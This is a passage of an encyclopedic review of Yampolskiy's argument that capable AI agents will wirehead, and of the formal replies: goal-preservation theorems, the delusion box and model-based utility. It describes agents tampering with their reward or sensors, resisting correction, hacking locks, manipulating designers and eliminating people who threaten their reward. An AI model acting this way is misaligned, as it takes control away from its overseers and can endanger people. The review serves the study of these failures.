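# Yampolskiy's argument that capable AI agents will wirehead, and the replies to it

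## Yampolskiy's argument and the view it attacked

Wireheading means raising a measure of success directly instead of doing what the measure stands for. The word comes from experiments on rats. Writers on AI use it for a failure that could affect any machine built to maximise a score, in which the machine neglects its task and pursues the score itself. Around 2010, several researchers argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not do this, because a faked score would bring it no closer to its goal. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described their view as the accepted one and disputed it in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). He concluded that wireheading in capable self-improving machines "remains an unsolved problem".

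Yampolskiy used "wireheading" broadly, to cover both agents that rewrite their own goals and agents that keep their goals but corrupt the sensors or signals by which they judge progress. Some later writers keep only the second meaning. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), for instance, treats wireheading as interference with the way an agent's rewards reach it, and so as a special case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in any unintended way.

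### From rats to Eurisko

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward area of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that sent a small current through the electrodes. In Yampolskiy's retelling, the rats pressed the lever constantly and crossed an electrified grid to reach it. They lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. He sees the same pattern in people who counterfeit money, students who hack into school computers to change their grades, and companies that pay for good reviews. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls what they get "counterfeit utility", meaning a high score without the achievement it stands for.

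A reward signal is the number an agent receives as a score for its behaviour, which its designers may train or build it to increase. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the software that produces this number as an object that converts information about the state of things into a real number. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to outcomes or histories, and the agent uses it to rank its options. It can be about the world, such as how many chess games the agent wins, and need not be about any number the agent receives. Yampolskiy often treats the reward signal and the utility function as the same thing, and much of the dispute depends on whether they are.

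Finally, self-modification means that an agent changes its own program, including its utility function or its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent can in principle do this if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile enough actuators.

Yampolskiy gave only two machine cases, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could change its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning, because it had altered its rules of judgement to value making no errors as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. In the other case, Eurisko rated its rules by giving them credit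 for contributing to good results. One rule earned a very high rating without contributing anything, because all it did was look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

Eurisko produced one corrupted goal and one corrupted score. Neither account gives any sign that the program predicted the effects of the change, so the cases are limited evidence about agents that do predict such effects. Yampolskiy himself calls them "mostly interesting as proofs of concept".

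Yampolskiy worries that stronger machines could be dangerous as well as idle. A program that can edit the points it gets for each action might raise an action's value from one point to a million, and end up spending all its time changing these values. A machine trying to get the largest possible total might turn more and more matter into memory to store a bigger number. It might also kill people because they could interfere with its reward.

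### Why a rational agent would leave its goals alone

The opposing view starts from how a rational agent chooses. The agent has a utility function *U*, predicts what each available action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest expected *U*. Replacing *U* with some other function is just one more action, and the agent has only its present function to judge it by. It will make the change only if

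$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{rewrite}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{leave alone}].$$

The score that the new function would give the future does not affect the agent's choice. Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, says that such an agent chooses by its current function, "not according to whatever utility function it may have in the future".

The best-known illustration comes from Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect both their utility functions and their measurements of utility. His example is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it wins over its future, and which keeps a running count in memory. The machine could increment the counter without playing chess. But before acting, it consults its model of the world, which includes a model of itself, and predicts that its future self would spend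 its time incrementing the counter and win no more games. That future is bad according to its current utility function, so Omohundro concludes that the machine will work hard to prevent such a change.

This holds only if the machine represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that if the designers write the utility function as "make this register as big as possible", the machine will increment the register. He claimed that intelligence protects a machine from wireheading only if its utility function refers to the thing the designers wanted.

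Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is an informal thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and predicts that he would probably kill some after taking it. Yampolskiy quotes the passage from Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), including its conclusion that under ordinary circumstances rational agents will modify themselves only in ways that preserve their preferences over final outcomes. Yudkowsky called this a folk theorem, meaning a result that people in the field accept without a canonical proof.

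Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general principle goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to bring about its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The principle concerns only final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust its promises, or because others have preferences about its goals. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might drop part of its utility function if that part is unlikely to be worth the resources needed to store it. Omohundro had listed similar cases. None of these cases involves an agent choosing an easier goal to get a better score.

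Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is often discussed with goal-content integrity, but it is a separate claim. It holds that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) might care only about the decimals of pi. Goal-content integrity is about whether an agent that already has a goal will keep it. One could accept that a pi-calculating superintelligence is possible and still wonder whether it would go on calculating pi once it could edit itself. Yampolskiy's 2014 paper never mentions orthogonality, and his argument mainly concerns goal-content integrity.

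Brian Tomasik (2014) also thought that many agents would avoid wireheading, either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would lower their goal satisfaction. But he was less sure than Omohundro, calling his own argument speculative and saying that experience with real AIs might prove it wrong.

### Yampolskiy's reasons for doubt

The longest reply in Yampolskiy's paper is about prediction. Everyone in the previous camp assumes that an agent knows what a change to itself would do. Yampolskiy argues that the universe is chaotic and that the outcome of some processes can be learned only by running them. He concludes that perfect rationality is impossible and that an agent can at best be right with high probability. If an agent judged the consequences of changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which would be superhuman, and its errors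 were independent, it would have about a 37% chance of making a hundred such decisions without an error, and about a 0.004% chance of making a thousand. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence will make trillions of decisions per second, and infers that it "will go astray as soon as it is turned on". The arithmetic is correct, but the trillions include decisions of every kind, while the 1% error rate applies only to decisions about the reward function.

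He then turns to Gandhi. In the thought experiment Gandhi somehow knows exactly what the pill does. A real agent that comes across a pill would have to analyse its composition and work out the effect on its own biochemistry, and Yampolskiy thinks a perfect analysis of that kind is next to impossible. (Gandhi could of course leave unknown pills alone, though an agent bent on improving itself has to swallow some of them.)

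The calculation is harder still when a modification's effects are spread over time. Suppose one modification yields ten units of value immediately and none afterwards, while another yields one unit a year. The first is better over five years, but the second is better over twenty. The agent's choice therefore depends on its time horizon and on how it discounts the future. A perfectly rational agent would have to evaluate every self-modification at infinitely many future moments, with limited time and computing power. This difficulty does not by itself make wireheading more likely than any other mistake.

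His next suggestion differs in giving the agent a motive. An agent that fully understands its own design may conclude that its particular function serves an "overall meta-goal" of fulfilling goals, whatever they are. It could then swap its hard goal for an easy one with high rewards, fulfil that, and so enter what Yampolskiy calls "wirehead heaven". He offers this as a possibility and spends only a few sentences on it, though it is the one place where he directly challenges the logic of the chess machine. He does not try to show that an agent's design contains any such goal beyond the one its utility function expresses.

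Yampolskiy's last argument is that intelligence does not stop some people from wireheading, since they take drugs knowing quite well what drugs do. He cites a 2010 paper by Satoshi Kanazawa and Josephine Hellberg for the claim that smarter people are more likely to experiment with drugs. He argues that people wirehead because they have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily. Without a real goal, he says, wireheading is as valid as any other activity.

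That explanation makes the example less useful to his case. If people wirehead because they lack a fixed goal, their behavior is little evidence about a machine with an explicit utility function, which is the kind Omohundro and Yudkowsky were discussing.

### What he concedes, and why locks would fail

Yampolskiy writes that people with a passion for a cause, such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are less likely to wirehead than people who drift from one activity to another, and that someone with a goal they would not give up for anything is "essentially wirehead proof". Commitment comes in degrees, so the tendency to wirehead does too. This concedes most of what his opponents wanted, provided that designers can give a machine a goal of that kind. Yampolskiy deliberately left the question of how a machine first gets its goals to future work.

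Yampolskiy also makes smaller concessions. He says that simple reinforcement learners (programs that learn from reward) do wirehead, because they only maximize the reward signal, but he expects agents whose utility functions encode states of the real world to be more resistant. He writes that future superintelligent AIs will be able to distinguish a goal from its proxy. He accepts that where many machines compete for resources, those that wirehead will stagnate and lose to the rest, but he doubts that this would restrain a superintelligence, because it is more likely to end up with no rivals.

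One possible defence is to put the reward function where the agent cannot reach it. Lenat did this with Eurisko by separating the reward function's code from the code the program could modify. Yampolskiy expects hiding or hardwiring the function to work for early systems and for anything below human level, but to backfire against a superintelligence. In his view, an agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access, and it is likely to hack any security or get a third party to do it. If it works out that its designers limited its access on purpose, it may try to influence them by any means necessary. Letting the agent edit the function but resetting it after a while also fails, because a series of temporary edits adds up to the same undesirable state.

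Omohundro also thought that locks would fail. He considered giving a machine a revulsion at changing its own code, and predicted that it would get around this by building proxy agents or by running a modifiable layer on top of the original program. But the machine he describes breaks barriers because they stand between it and its goal, and a chess machine would not advance its goal of playing chess by breaking into its own utility function. Yampolskiy's case against locks shows that a superintelligence could get at its reward function, but leaves open whether it would want to.

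### An unsolved problem or a prediction?

A reader could take the 2014 paper to claim only that nobody has shown capable agents to be safe from wireheading, or to make the stronger claim that such agents will tend to wirehead.

The abstract and conclusion of Yampolskiy's paper support the weaker claim. He says that the problem is "still far from being completely solved", and that nothing precludes a smart self-improving system from corrupting its reward function by mistake while optimising its reward mechanism. His remarks about the pill and the time horizon also support only the weaker claim, and he says only that the meta-goal "may provide a loophole".

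The stronger claim rests mainly on one sentence, which makes the drastic prediction that the machine will go astray as soon as someone turns it on. But an agent can go astray without wireheading. If it damages its goals by accident, it could end up with any goal, including a harder one. Only the meta-goal would push it towards easy rewards, so the stronger claim depends on the part of the paper that Yampolskiy argues for least.

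Yampolskiy made the claim more strongly in an interview, *Will Machines Have Mental Illness?*, published when his book on superintelligence was new: "Pretty much any intelligent enough system will figure out how to game the system." He had just been speaking of reward-based systems, so he may have meant only those, and he gave no new argument. Judging by its outline, the book, Yampolskiy (2015), *Artificial Superintelligence*, adds none either. Its chapter "Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines" opens almost word for word like the paper and keeps nearly all of its section headings. When he republished the material as a chapter under the paper's original title, its abstract still described the problem as unsolved.

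In a later paper, *Emergence of addictive behaviors in reinforcement learning agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir modelled wireheading as a psychological disorder and studied addictive policies in simple learning programs that play the video game Snake. These programs are reward-driven agents, whose vulnerability to wireheading nobody disputed.

More surprisingly, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accept that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. Their paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, is about machines that change their goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. They suggest that a machine that seems to abandon its goal for its counter had the counter as its goal all along, and that its designers were mistaken about what they had built. This is very nearly Omohundro's point about the register, and it is hard to reconcile with a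 meta-goal.

Yampolskiy has, by contrast, broadened the error argument. In September 2026, he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people could not control a general superintelligence, because that would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. In the 2014 argument, the fatal mistake was one the agent made about its own reward function. Now any failure anywhere in the system is enough, and the conclusion no longer depends on whether the machine would wirehead.

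## Would a capable agent rewrite its own goals?

### Dewey's agent

When Yampolskiy quotes Dewey on agents that choose by their current utility function, he is quoting a description of the observation-utility maximizer, a design from Dewey (2011), *Learning What to Value*. Dewey wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learners aim at expected reward even where people want something else. An observation-utility maximizer receives no reward. It has a utility function *U* that assigns a value to an interaction history *h*, meaning the whole record of what the agent does and observes. At each step it takes the action *a* with the highest

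$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a)\,U(h),$$

where *P* is the probability that the agent gives to a history if it takes that action. The *U* in this sum is the function the agent has now, even if the action would replace it.

In a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) started about Dewey's paper, Curt Welch objected that the agent Dewey proposed was only a reward learner under another name. Once built, Welch argued, the machine would contain hardware that calculates the value of each action and hardware that picks actions to maximize that value. He saw the hardware that calculates value as a source of reward like any other. The agent can also physically modify it, so the wirehead problem "is always on the table" for a sufficiently intelligent agent. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, made a similar point algebraically by defining a reward equal to the agent's expected utility.

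Dewey answered that a reward is an observation an agent receives from its environment, so calling an internal quantity a reward does not make the agent a reward learner. A reward maximizer cares about what its rewarder will do in the future and will manipulate the rewarder if it can. An observation-utility maximizer does not try to make its utility function return high values later. Dewey granted that it might be able to alter the function but saw no reason why it would want to.

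Welch's description fits two machines. One uses its calculator to score each predicted future and takes the action with the best score. The other takes whichever action will make the calculator show the highest number afterwards. Either machine could tamper with its calculator, but only the second would gain anything by doing so.

Later in the thread, Welch objected on practical grounds that no actual machine could forecast every possible history, as Dewey's formula requires. Welch expected real machines to learn which choices had worked well in similar circumstances and to repeat them without looking ahead. Such an agent would not predict how a rewrite would affect its goal, so Dewey's argument does not apply to it. Tyler disagreed and expected intelligent machines to predict their future inputs at some level of abstraction.

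### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues worked out how much an agent's decision about rewriting its goals depends on the calculation it carries out. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy the agent will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

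They compare three agents. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, and it predicts that its future self will follow the new policy. In symbols, with *V* for the value of continuing under the policy π in the superscript, they value an action as follows:

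$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}]$$

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which its initial utility function simply copies. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to the constant 1. Suppose that it expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it plays properly and 0.1 if it stops caring about its moves, and that γ is 0.9. The three agents then value the command like this:

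| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Theorem 14 generalises the top row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is optimal whatever else it does, because every later step then scores 1 and the total reaches its maximum. Everitt and colleagues worry that such an agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, though they concede it might equally not mind being switched off. Switching to the constant function is wireheading in Yampolskiy's broader sense, but Everitt and colleagues reserve the word for interference with evidence or reward from the environment.

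An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification (Theorem 15). It is therefore indifferent to changing its goal, and may damage itself by accident.

Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the current policy is still optimal by that function, and the agent considers a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, choosing that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. The agent therefore chooses a successor that acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice.

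Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since these agents maximize the quantity that defines good performance. The theorem is still useful because it shows that designers need not penalize self-modification, which leaves a realistic agent free to make its code faster. But the proof assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each self-modification does, and it does not cover corrupted inputs.

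Designers also don't always want an agent to keep its goal. A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, and it may remove a built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### The meta-goal

An agent with Yampolskiy's meta-goal is a hedonistic agent, meaning it wants its future self to be satisfied by whatever standard that future self has. Theorem 14 confirms that such an agent would rewrite its own goals, as he feared.

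A realistic agent would not choose to become hedonistic. Doing so is itself a self-modification, and the chess agent would predict that its hedonistic successor would set its utility to 1 and play badly. This holds even if the agent fully understands its own design, as Yampolskiy supposes. It may learn that it is a system that pursues whatever its utility function specifies, but this new belief doesn't change the function it uses to rank its options. The belief would lead it to rewrite its goals only if it already valued goal fulfilment as such.

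The meta-goal is more plausible as a warning to designers, who might build a hedonistic agent without noticing. Everitt and colleagues think people who don't account for self-modification are likely to build agents with one of the two faulty value functions.

Dewey's own preferred design looks at first like a hedonistic agent. His value learners begin without a settled utility function and learn one from experience, so they must take account of what they will value later. *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a delivery drone that has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have after taking them. This need not permit wireheading, because a fixed rule determines how much weight each possible utility function gets after each history:

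$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

Overwriting the memory that stores the weights does not change the rule the agent now uses to evaluate that history. The inner sum is a single fixed function of the history, so a value learner is a kind of observation-utility maximizer. It could still go wrong if the rule gave more weight to utility functions that are easy to satisfy after actions the agent could take at will.

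### How often can an agent afford to be wrong?

Yampolskiy's argument from error does not need a meta-goal. If an agent makes *n* independent decisions and gets each one wrong with probability *p*, its chance of making no mistake is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To have a 99% chance of making a trillion decisions without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. Yampolskiy allowed it one in a hundred. At his rate of a trillion decisions per second, a 99% chance of going a year without an error would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻²².

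However, an agent that considered one change to its utility function a day, with an error rate of one in a million, would have a 99% chance of keeping its goal intact for more than 27 years. It could also reject any change it was unsure about. Wrongly rejecting a useful change leaves the goal intact, so only wrongly accepted changes threaten it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, is an extreme example of this caution. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility.

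Yampolskiy can reasonably reply that a self-improving agent cannot decline every change, and that a change that corrupts its goal may look like routine maintenance. He describes an accident of this kind in his conclusion.

An agent's chance of avoiding errors over many decisions also depends on whether those errors are independent. Suppose one design in a hundred has a flaw that makes it misjudge every change, while the others never err. An agent picked at random has a 1% chance of error on each decision, but a 99% chance of making a trillion decisions without one. Assuming independence can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Seven independent checks that each miss 1% of bad changes would bring the error rate down to 10⁻¹⁴, but an agent that repeats a check with the same faulty model of itself will probably miss the same changes each time.

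The error rate need not stay constant either. If it starts at 1% and halves with each decision, the agent has about a 98% chance of never making a mistake, however long it runs. If it falls more slowly, to 1% divided by the number of decisions so far, the agent will eventually make a mistake, but it has about a 75% chance of making none in its first trillion decisions. An agent that improves itself might lower its error rate in a similar way, or it might make itself harder to understand and err more often.

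An accidental change could leave the agent with any goal, so such mistakes would lead to wireheading only if something biased them towards easy rewards. Search could create that bias. An agent that considers many changes and adopts the one that looks best will tend to pick changes it has overrated, and a change that inflates its own rating will look very good. Eurisko's parasite rule gained its high rating this way. Yampolskiy does not develop this argument, and it applies only if the agent, when evaluating changes, can mistake a higher score for progress on its present goal.

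### Which errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to Theorem 16 when the agent is slightly imperfect. They distinguish errors in optimization, where an agent does not always take the best action, from errors in knowledge, where it optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, picture of the world or discount factor.

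Errors in optimization can be disastrous. Take an agent whose choices at the start cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step *t* its expected loss, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so a huge loss in the distant future can count as a tiny error now. With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can obtain is 100. If ε is 0.01, the bound allows it to lose everything after about 917 steps. A single early mistake could cause this, because the agent could choose a successor that behaves well for a long time and then stops.

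This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit, that nobody corrects it and that it does not reason explicitly about its own unreliability. Someone who cares as little about the future as the discount factor implies loses only ε. But the result is worrying if designers care about the long run and added discounting for convenience.

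Errors in knowledge do not grow in this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly by a slightly wrong standard will not pick a successor that does worse by that standard, so self-modification adds nothing to its worst-case loss. That loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99, the loss from an error of 0.01 in the utility function is at most 2 out of 100, but the bound is about 99.5 for an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next.

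Most of Yampolskiy's examples appear to involve errors in knowledge. Gandhi does not know what the pill does, the universe is too chaotic to predict, and an agent may use the wrong time horizon. Only his remark about limited time and computing power clearly concerns optimization. On this reading, the theorems count against his argument, because most of the errors he describes are of a kind that self-modification does not make worse.

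The results about knowledge do not cover Gandhi's pill. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, an agent with wrong beliefs is wrong about its environment but still knows exactly which policy it is choosing for its future self, whereas Gandhi does not know what the pill will do to him. If he swallows the wrong one, he has in effect chosen a bad successor, as an imperfect optimizer might. Everitt and colleagues list the same gap as a problem for future work. The theorems therefore do not settle Yampolskiy's doubt, because an agent could still do worse by its original goal, though this need not take the form of wireheading.

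### Do unstable goals refute orthogonality?

The orthogonality thesis requires only that great intelligence can be combined with a goal such as calculating the decimals of pi. A superintelligence that pursued this goal for a year and then changed it would still have combined the two. The change would count against a stronger thesis, that such combinations last. Goal-content integrity supports the stronger thesis, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it as a default for instrumentally rational agents.

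Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström explore exceptions to this default. The preprint title of their 2020 paper referred to a violation of the orthogonality thesis, which they narrowed to the "strong" orthogonality thesis in the published title. They define the strong thesis as the claim that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in any given environment. The weak thesis is that for more or less any goal and level of intelligence, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Their examples depend on the environment, so they challenge only the strong thesis.

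In their opening story, programmers consider switching off a machine that cares only about paperclips. It could promise to look after them, but they would not believe it, because its future self would have no reason to keep the promise. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to their desires, and expects to make more paperclips as a result. In another case, a machine that expects enemies makes itself hate green paperclips and lets them see the change. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

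Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes produce more paperclips by giving up that goal than by keeping it and changing only its behaviour, because other agents may respond to the goal itself if they can observe it. Their examples do not contradict Theorem 16, which assumes that what an agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails once others can read the agent's utility function and react to it.

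An agent can change its goals in several steps, each sensible by the goals it has at the time, and end up with goals that are terrible by its original ones. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to the other's goal. A third machine, whose goals favor thumbtacks and oppose paperclips, then threatens war unless both adopt its values. Agreeing serves their new, mixed goals better than fighting, so the former paperclip maximizer ends up with the goal of ridding the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on any later change also being an improvement by its original goal, though its allies might then trust it less.

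None of these machines changes its goal to get one that is easier to satisfy. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström expect that fierce enough competition would make machines converge on goals suited to survival, which would make wireheading unlikely. They expect a machine that quickly becomes the most powerful agent to keep its goals, since it doesn't need to please anyone. Yampolskiy had argued in 2014 that a superintelligence without rivals would escape the competitive pressure against wireheading, but on the later account it would also lose its main reason to change its goals.

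## Would a capable agent tamper with its senses or reward signal?

The theorems about self-modification don't rule out sensor tampering, because an agent can corrupt its sensors without changing its utility function. If that function scores the agent's observations, false observations can score as high as true ones.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modelled this opportunity as a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a program for the box, and the box applies the program to the world's output before it reaches the agent. The initial program leaves that output unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program and so choose what it observes. The box represents any real way for an agent to control its observations, such as reprogramming the hardware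 that delivers reward.

The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. They differ in what they value. The reinforcement learner values reward, a number between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of its observations. It can therefore use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step.

It has to believe in the box first. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Ring and Orseau compare the options on terms that favour honesty: using a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, and an honest agent in a world without a box earns the full reward of 1. Using the box is then worth at least *P*, and honest work is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will use the box at the latest when

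$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 2/3 for an agent that earns 0.5 by honest work and about 0.91 for one that earns 0.9. Success at the task therefore makes an agent harder to tempt, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the full reward. Ring and Orseau assume that enough exploration will take the agent past the threshold. Under that assumption, greater ability makes tampering more likely, because a better explorer finds the box sooner. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* includes a short proof for the case with no uncertainty. If some action always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most *r*, tampering is better by at least 1 − *r*, whatever the discount factor.

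The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once its observations show that it has reached a goal, and every extra step halves that utility. Faking the observations is usually quicker than reaching the goal. If faking them takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations perfectly predictable.

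Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, or at least does not use it consistently. It wants to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for general AI, though most people who build a machine want it to do something besides learn. Knowledge-seeking agents can also get stuck on noise. In *AIXIjs*, a set of simulations of such agents in small grid worlds, Aslanides (2017) found that two of three knowledge-seeking designs settled on the one tile that gave rewards at random, because everything else in the grid had become predictable. One of the two had nearly the same utility function as Ring and Orseau's agent. The third design, which valued only what it learned, did not get stuck there.

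Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not call them theorems. They add that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility, would be vulnerable to the delusion box, because using the box does raise a reward learner's expected utility.

### Wireheading and survival

One might hope that a machine with a permanent reward of 1 would at least be harmless. To test this, Ring and Orseau made the agent's code part of the environment, where other things could alter it. (AIXI itself assumes that it stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since formalised several ways in which it fails as a model of an agent inside its world.)

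They worked out a special case in which the agent's code either stays as it is or is replaced by a simpleton program that always does the same thing and makes the box show a reward of 0. The box can change the reward while leaving the agent's other information intact. The best policy is to fix the reward at 1 permanently, so that it falls below 1 only if the agent loses its code. An agent that aimed only to preserve its code would value each future the same as this agent does, so the two would behave identically.

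This result is about an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau only assume that a learning agent would come to act the same way. The result also leaves open what survival requires. If nothing threatens the agent, it may stay passive. But people who can switch it off are a threat, and unlike a drug user, this agent can still reason and observe its surroundings. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are less able to deal with threats, because they have to overwrite their observations to get their utility and so can no longer see what is happening around them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before using the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure. That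 is speculation, but it supports Yampolskiy's worry that a wireheading machine might kill people who could interfere with its reward.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

The agents that use the box all have utility functions defined on their observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should instead infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. He took the idea from his own case. He cared about the happiness of his dogs, which he believed were resting in the kitchen although he could neither see nor hear them. A delusion that hid their real condition would have made it harder for him to look after them.

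In one of his two worked examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the other, which gives an average of

$$\frac{3 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875.$$

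If the agent uses a delusion box to replace what it sees, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. More generally, the agent needs accurate estimates of the world to get utility, and it needs unaltered observations to make those estimates. Hibbard notes an exception in a fully deterministic world, where an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing more from observing it.

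He later applied the same reasoning to drugs in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), writing that he does not become a meth addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. This explains why an informed person might abstain, but Yampolskiy's examples were people who use drugs.

Hibbard admits that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents. His method also requires designers to describe what they care about, such as a particular person's health, before the agent has learned its model. The agent must then find that thing in the model, and the description may match nothing there. The model also has to be accurate, though Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

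A more basic difficulty is that a good model of the world includes the agent's own sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the counterexample of an agent with the utility function

$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s)),$$

where *u′*(*s*) is the reward that the state *s* deserves and *d*ₛ is whatever the sensor does to that reward in that state. This is a perfectly good function of the state of the world. It has its highest value when the sensor always shows the maximum, so the agent will tamper with the sensor. It is Omohundro's register again, now inside a world model.

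Everitt and Hutter prove that the incentive disappears if the utility function ignores the condition of the sensor. Hibbard objected privately that his functions differ in spirit from the ones in their proof, and they answered that a similar argument seems to rule out the incentive for both. The counterexample does not apply to Hibbard's two agents, but it shows that a designer can follow his method and still build an agent that wireheads.

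### Reward as evidence

Nobody knows how to write a utility function for an aim as vague as making people happy. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because people only have to reward what they like. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this advantage in a design they call value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it does not know.

In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state. A judge who has the true utility function sees the state and sends the matching reward through a sensor that the agent may have altered. The agent uses the reward it observes to update its beliefs about which utility function is true, and values the state accordingly. The update keeps only the functions that assign the observed reward to that state, so the state's expected utility equals that reward. By itself, the update therefore leaves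 the agent with the same reason to fake the reward as any reinforcement learner.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's choice of actions. The agent has two ways of predicting the reward *r* in a state *s*. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that its sensor will show *r*, allowing for any tampering. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give *s* the value *r*. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

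$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

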